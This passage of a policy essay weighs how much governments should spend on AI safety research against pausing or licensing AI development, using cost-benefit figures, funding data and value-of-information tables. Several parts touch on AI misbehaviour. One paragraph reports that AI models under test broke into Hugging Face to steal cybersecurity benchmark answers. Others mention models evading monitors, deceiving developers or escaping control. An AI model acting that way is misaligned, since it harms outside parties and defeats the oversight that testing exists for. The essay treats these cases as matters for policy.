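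### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Large figures like these may not depend on giving weight to trillions of future people. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the tests the American government already applies to road safety and pollution are enough to justify much higher spending.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI with estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and put the total risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people at about 1.85 percent per decade. They propose a ten-year programme against all three threats, costing less than $400 billion, and expect it to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.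 Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if the calculation included nobody else.

The valuation is deliberately cautious. With a more typical value of life, a lower discount rate and Shulman and Thornley's best estimate of the risk reduction, 0.5 points, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. The weak step in the argument is the assumed reduction of 0.1 points, which they support mainly by saying that the programme would surely prevent a catastrophe in one out of a thousand possible worlds. Most of the money would also go to biosecurity, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so even if the whole programme is worthwhile, the AI part might not be.

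But the AI safety spending needs to reduce risk only slightly to be worthwhile. If lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion is worth spending when it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one part in 6,500 of a ten percent baseline risk. A decade of competent research could probably do that.

Their cautious valuation can also replace the value of life in the rough formula. If avoiding 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth $646 billion, avoiding a certain catastrophe is worth $646 trillion. Multiplying that by a ten percent risk and an *η* of 0.01 gives $646 billion over a decade, or about $65 billion a year. This figure is more useful to a government than 15.8 percent of GDP, although it rests on the same guess about effectiveness.

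Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to go much further on behalf of future generations. If the loss of those generations outweighed everything else, governments should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. They also expect returns to fall steeply once governments have paid for the best projects, partly because projects overlap. If one project halves a risk, a second project that would have halved it on its own removes only half as much.

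### What is being spent

Governments spend very little by comparison. Congress gave CAISI, the American testing centre, $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request for more funding. That is about three cents per American. In October, Britain announced an additional £120 million ($161 million) for its AI Security Institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

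Donors spend more, and the largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The plans collected in *ai safety funder bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion for all the main donors in 2026, roughly three times the 2025 total. Many entries are estimates, and some money is counted twice because donors give to one another. Even so, Shulman and Thornley's figure of less than $100 million a year is clearly out of date.

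Company spending is the largest unknown, because there seem to be no comparable public figures for what the leading developers spend internally on alignment. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to help operators of essential services defend against cyberattacks, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort* (2026). That could prevent serious harm, but it does little to keep a superintelligent system under control.

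Goldman Sachs projects about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. Donors expect to give less than one dollar to safety for every $500 of that investment. Reaching $65 billion a year would take 36 times their present total. Counting companies' in-house safety work would narrow the gap, but that work would have to exceed $60 billion a year to close it.

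Too little is spent on safety partly because whoever pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

### People and time

Money may not buy useful work quickly. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Good researchers take years to train, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In Jones's model, by contrast, the speed of spending doesn't change how much risk a dollar removes.

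This is a strong objection to raising spending to $65 billion next year, but a much weaker one to doubling it. If poor projects made spending only a tenth as effective, with an *η* of 0.001, the calculation would still support $6.5 billion a year, more than three times what donors plan to give. Some of the money could also be used immediately, on more computing power for safety researchers and on higher salaries to attract people who now work on making models more capable. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea.

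Organisations take time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than the same amount in two years. Slow research is a reason to start spending early. If time turns out to be much scarcer than money, it is also a reason to combine the spending with a pause.

### Side effects

Safety research can speed up the development of dangerous systems. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, and tools for understanding how models work can help engineers improve them. In principle, the extra risk could outweigh the benefit.

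In Gan's model, a six-week halt by the whole industry lowers a ten percent risk by about one percentage point. By that estimate, safety research that brought dangerous systems forward by six weeks would have to lower the risk by roughly a point in other ways to avoid raising it overall. Most projects seem unlikely to speed up development that much, since companies already spend far more on making models capable than anyone spends on safety. Donors and governments can also favour work with fewer commercial uses, such as independent testing, security against theft, and ways of catching a model that is trying to deceive its developers. Research that mainly makes products more reliable needs less public money, because companies have their own reasons to pay for it.

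A political side effect could be more serious, because companies can point to their safety budgets when someone proposes restraint, and many safety organisations depend on AI wealth. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) describes independent scrutiny of AI as increasingly dependent on the value of the companies being examined. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate a breach by OpenAI's AI agents. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

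Anthropic has since gone public, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its founders have promised 80 percent of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A long pause would probably lower the value of those shares, so it could shrink safety budgets just when researchers had gained time to use them. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed the safety field is to a crash in AI companies' value. One commenter suggested that the loss might matter less if AI progress had also slowed, but a pause is only useful if researchers keep working during it.

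Safety research still has value, and a pause or a licensing system would need it too. But funding it would backfire if it displaced a more effective policy. Suppose safety spending removes one percentage point of risk and an effective halt would remove eight. The spending does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of that halt by more than 12.5 percentage points. Supporters can reduce that danger by asking for both the spending and the stronger policy, and by finding money that doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill.

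Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and spending the revenue on safety research. If half of American AI investment went to GPUs, a 5 percent tax would raise about $15 billion a year, eight times what donors expect to give. The tax would also make development slightly more expensive. If a pause stopped purchases of new chips, the tax would stop raising money, and governments would need other revenue or savings from earlier tax receipts.

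### Spending and permission

If nobody may impose a ten percent risk of catastrophe on others without their consent, spending money on safety does not make it permissible. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping person's life does not gain the right to do so by funding research into safer revolvers. Cost-benefit analysis is based on what people would pay to avoid a risk, not on whether they consent to it. Shulman and Thornley's calculation also uses Americans' willingness to pay, though most of the people exposed to the risk from AI live elsewhere.

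The prohibition applies to developing the dangerous system, so it gives governments and donors no reason to withhold money from research that protects the people at risk. A company that refuses to stop still owes those people every reasonable precaution, just as a drunk driver who won't pull over should at least slow down. But the company cannot answer the objection to developing the system by spending more on safety, however much it spends.

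## Doing only more research

Someone can believe that the risk of catastrophe is around ten percent and still want governments only to do more research for now. Research is cheap, and unlike a pause or a licensing requirement, it doesn't restrict the people who build or use AI.

The case for doing only more research is better than campaigners usually admit. Nobody has been able to check the ten percent figure, and an unchecked figure may justify a research budget but not shutting down an industry. The drawbacks of a long halt are also more certain than its benefits. Researchers still disagree about whether slower progress would be safer, so a government that acts now could pick a policy that raises the risk. A few years of study might show which policy works. If the danger then proves real, governments can still restrain development, provided they have time and know how.

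### Should governments use the number at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for keeping such figures out of policy altogether. They point out that insurers can base their estimates on thousands of past car accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones because they understand the physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor a theory to work from, so they rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among forecasters with good track records.

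Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a track record can show whom to trust. They imagine a forecaster whose only flaw is that she never gives a probability below 1 percent. On a standard scoring rule, showing that a perfect forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts. That overstates the difficulty, because the events she put at 1 percent would happen only half as often as she predicted, and a few thousand of those forecasts would be enough to show it. But skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to superintelligence, and no amount of scoring can settle whether it does.

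Their political argument is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious constraint on anyone who wants a ban. It also applies to the present arrangement, which exposes everyone to a risk because developers believe they can manage it, a belief that reasonable people also reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk from AI turns out to be negligible. They oppose restrictions on development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. One reader raised two objections that seem right. The first is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked why policies should have to work when the risk is negligible but not when it is high.

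The pair returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification should be. They prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society, to keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. They consider the latter approach brittle because rival states can match the best models within months.

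This argument works best against restrictions meant to stop criminals from misusing AI. If a company's own system escapes its control, the company is directly responsible, and a licensing law passed by a legislature would not bypass the democratic process. Such a law would be extraordinary only because it is precautionary. Resilience also may not help much against a system that is better than its defenders at everything.

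### What an answer would be worth

Research is valuable for a decision only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, an average of 10 percent. Suppose also that restraint would halve the risk, but that its drawbacks are as bad as six percentage points of risk.

| Choice | Net gain if the risk is 1% | Net gain if the risk is 19% | Average |
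|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain now | −5.5 points | 3.5 points | −1 point |
| Never restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the true risk, then choose | 0 | 3.5 points | 1.75 points |

Without more information, restraint fails the test because it gains five points on average and loses six. A government that could learn the true risk at once would restrain development only in the bad case, where the net gain is 3.5 points. The bad case has a 50 percent chance, so perfect information is worth 1.75 points. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation, that is about $11 trillion to the United States alone, enough to pay for any plausible research programme many times over.

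Real research is less reliable. If a study identifies the true case 80 percent of the time, the information is worth 0.85 points. A study that is right less than about 61 percent of the time is worth nothing, because even after an alarming result the average risk would stay below 12 percent, and halving a risk that small doesn't justify six points of drawbacks.

Learning whether restraint works can be as useful as learning the size of the risk. Suppose everyone knew that the risk was ten percent, but restraint was equally likely to remove nine points of it or one. Restraint would again remove five points on average, and finding out how much it actually removes would be worth 1.5 points. Much of the public argument is about the size of the risk, but a government choosing a policy has at least as much reason to pay for research on whether restraint works.

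The answer also has to come in time. If two fifths of the danger comes before the answer does, only 11.4 of the 19 points remain in the bad case. Restraint would then save 5.7 points, but its drawbacks would still amount to six. The government would not restrain development whatever it learned, so the information would be worth nothing. It loses all its value once about 37 percent of the danger has passed. This assumes that late restraint has the same drawbacks as early restraint. If the drawbacks also shrink by two fifths, to 3.6 points, the information is still worth 1.05 points.

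### Answers that come too late

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects basic disagreements about AI to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, an essay published in Time on 3 October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He says the figure isn't precise and reflects those disagreements. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he would pause development now.

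The 2022 tournament partly supports his pessimism. Participants had months to argue and were paid for persuading one another, yet few changed their minds. In an interview recorded in June, Irving also told Tom Reed that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, experiments on weaker models may reveal little about the smarter models that matter most.

Still, a government doesn't need to resolve every disagreement. In the example, it needs evidence that is right somewhat more than 61 percent of the time. Irving's argument is also weaker for someone who still puts the risk at ten percent than it is for him. At a 50 percent risk, restraint that halves the risk saves 25 points, and no study is needed to see that this exceeds its six-point downside. At ten percent, giving up on research only returns the government to the average case, where restraint falls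 one point short. Urgency alone doesn't justify restraint at that level of risk. The restraint must also have a smaller downside or reduce the risk more.

How long research can take depends partly on where the danger arises. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment, which they think will be slow, so there should be time to observe problems and respond. In a reply from the same year, *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, the AI Futures Project focuses on developers, who can use each new model in their own research with few obstacles. The group expected this to start a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and objected to setting aside risks merely because they are speculative or not yet immediate.

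If the AI Futures Project is right, the most important evidence will appear first inside a few companies, when little time is left to use it. People who favour doing only more research should therefore want a law that makes companies disclose it. Such a law would not limit development, but it would take time to pass. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised Amodei's earlier plan to start with transparency and add binding rules later. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and California's fairly light transparency law, SB 53, did not pass until September 2025. Waiting three years for legislation, on top of the time research takes, would use up the time most people think is left.

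### Tests that can delay a launch

Bostrom has modelled developers who use test results to decide when to launch a system capable of superintelligence. They don't know how dangerous the system is, and its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Safety work gradually reduces the risk, and the developers run a new test each time it has fallen by another fifth. They wait to launch until the results are good enough.

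Bostrom compares this with the best choice when no tests are available, in eight scenarios. The scenarios differ in how long such a system takes to arrive and in how fast safety work proceeds outside the burst of progress he expects just after it arrives.

| Years until the system exists | Ordinary safety progress per year | Effect of tests on the average delay | Effect of tests on the risk at launch |
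|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.15 years longer | 2.2 points lower |
| 0 | 10% | 2.07 years shorter | 1.5 points higher |
| 5 | 5% | 1.93 years longer | 2.9 points lower |
| 5 | 10% | 1.53 years longer | 3.6 points lower |
| 10 | 5% | 0.75 years longer | 0.9 points lower |
| 10 | 10% | 0.21 years shorter | No change |
| 20 | 5% | 0.37 years shorter | 0.3 points higher |
| 20 | 10% | 0.05 years shorter | No change |

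Tests lengthen the average delay in four of the eight scenarios and shorten it in the other four, but they improve the expected outcome in all eight, by 0.06 to 3.58 percent. In the second scenario the average risk at launch rises, but people still gain, because good results let developers launch safe systems two years sooner. By Bostrom's standard, which counts the lives of people now alive, this gain is worth the extra risk. Someone who cared mainly about humanity's long-run survival could disagree.

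The seven values average 50 percent, so the figures do not carry over to a ten percent risk. The gains are also small partly because Bostrom assumed infrequent and insensitive tests. The model's structure is more informative, because the developers hold the system back while they test it. Bostrom notes that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. Under a research-only policy, the launch goes ahead unless somebody later gets the authority to stop it. His results are therefore better evidence for licensing, where a failed test blocks a system, than for studying the risk while companies remain free to launch.

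### Research that makes action possible

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says safe development requires three abilities: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Learning whether the risk is 1 percent or 19 percent improves risk evaluation. Working out how inspectors could check that a rival country's data centres comply with an agreement improves capability restraint, even if it reveals nothing about the size of the risk.

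Verification research matters because an alarming answer is useless to a government that cannot act on it. Suppose governments would have a 20 percent chance of being able to enforce restraint when the answer arrives, and better verification would raise it to 60 percent. Perfect information would then be worth 0.35 points without verification research and 1.05 with it, a gain of 0.7 points. Better verification might also make restraint less intrusive. If it cut the drawbacks from six points to four, restraint would pass the test without further evidence about the danger.

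The companies' staff have asked for work of this kind. Fortune (2026) linked the alarm behind July's employee letter to an incident in which AI models being tested broke into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. According to experts cited by Fortune, the labs want neutral, government-backed ways to verify that everyone is slowing down together.

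Research of this kind takes years, so postponing it until the risk is clear could remove the option of restraint just when governments want it. Continued development also closes options, because developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, or take back a published method. A pause could close options too if governments could not easily lift it. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, considers it unlikely that the world would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, likens the worry to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, replies in effect that AI progress depends on a wave of investment, and that a pause would end it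 and make another hard to start.

wolajacy may be right about investors, but a slow restart is a drawback of a pause, and only a permanent halt would destroy the option. A slow restart would also ease the problem of overhang, since investors who had fled would not be paying for more chips.

To see how much reversibility matters in the example, suppose the answer arrives after two fifths of the danger has passed, and the drawbacks of restraint build up at the same rate as the danger.

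| Choice | Average gain if full restraint costs 6 points | Average gain if it costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain now and never lift it | −1 point | 1 point |
| Do research first and restrain if the risk is 19% | 1.05 points | 1.65 points |
| Restrain now and lift it if the risk is 1% | 0.65 points | 2.05 points |

Restraining development while research continues is the better choice if the losses from restraint are small enough and governments really would lift it in response to reassuring findings. Otherwise, research should come first. Supporters of a pause therefore have a practical reason to include credible conditions for ending it.

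### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments can also adopt triggers now. A trigger is a rule that a particular finding will bring a particular policy into force without another vote. Suppose research gives an answer after a fifth of the danger has passed, another fifth would pass before a law could be enacted, and restraint still loses six points when it starts late. Without a trigger, the information is worth nothing, because restraint would save less than it loses. With one, the political argument has already been held, so in the bad case restraint starts immediately, saving 7.6 points and losing six. The information is then worth 0.8 points on average.

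Research becomes a conditional policy when it is tied to a binding trigger, such as a rule that a pause or licensing scheme starts once the evidence meets a stated condition. A promise to "take the findings seriously" is not a binding trigger. Neither is a company's promise to stop if it becomes convinced that safe development is impossible, because the company chooses the standard and judges whether the evidence meets it.

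Choosing the condition is hard because nobody can directly measure a 12 percent risk. The trigger has to be something observable, and the wrong measure can set it off too early or never. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Forecasters gave it 96 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams, which they think means little for policy. They would rather forecast measures such as effects on employment or military spending on AI. For loss of control, better triggers might be a model that carries out most of a company's AI research, or one that repeatedly evades its monitors outside a test. An independent body should judge whether the condition holds, because a narrow reading would be worth billions of dollars to companies.

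The rule must also specify what happens if the evidence is still unclear at the deadline. If development then continues, a developer can avoid restraint by keeping the evidence unclear. If development stops until the evidence improves, the developer has a strong reason to help the researchers. The second version is a pause with a delayed start, and many people who now favour only research would refuse to sign it. Their refusal would suggest that they object to restraint itself more than to the lack of evidence.

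### Stopping at research

A person can consistently call the risk unacceptable in the comparative sense and ask only for research, which in the example is better than carrying on by 1.75 points. But they have to believe that the findings could change the policy and would come soon enough, and they have to explain why safety investment or a modest licence wouldn't be better still. Someone who would oppose restraint whatever the research found cannot defend research as a way of deciding whether to support it.

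Doing only more research is much harder to justify for someone who calls the risk unacceptable because it is above a limit. Even a 1 percent risk over a decade is about ten times the limit that HSE would apply to the public, so learning whether the true figure is 1 percent or 19 percent would not change the verdict. They could stop at research only if no available policy would bring the risk under the limit, or even lower it with tolerable drawbacks, and the research would then have to look for one that could. With a looser limit, say 5 percent, learning the true figure could change the verdict, but they would still need a reason to let development continue while the average estimate was twice the limit.

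If the objection is that nobody may impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, a developer cannot answer it by promising to study the risk. A university or foundation that isn't imposing the risk can do only research because others are better placed to campaign or legislate, even if it believes the companies ought to stop today. A government with the power to stop them cannot justify doing only research in the same way.
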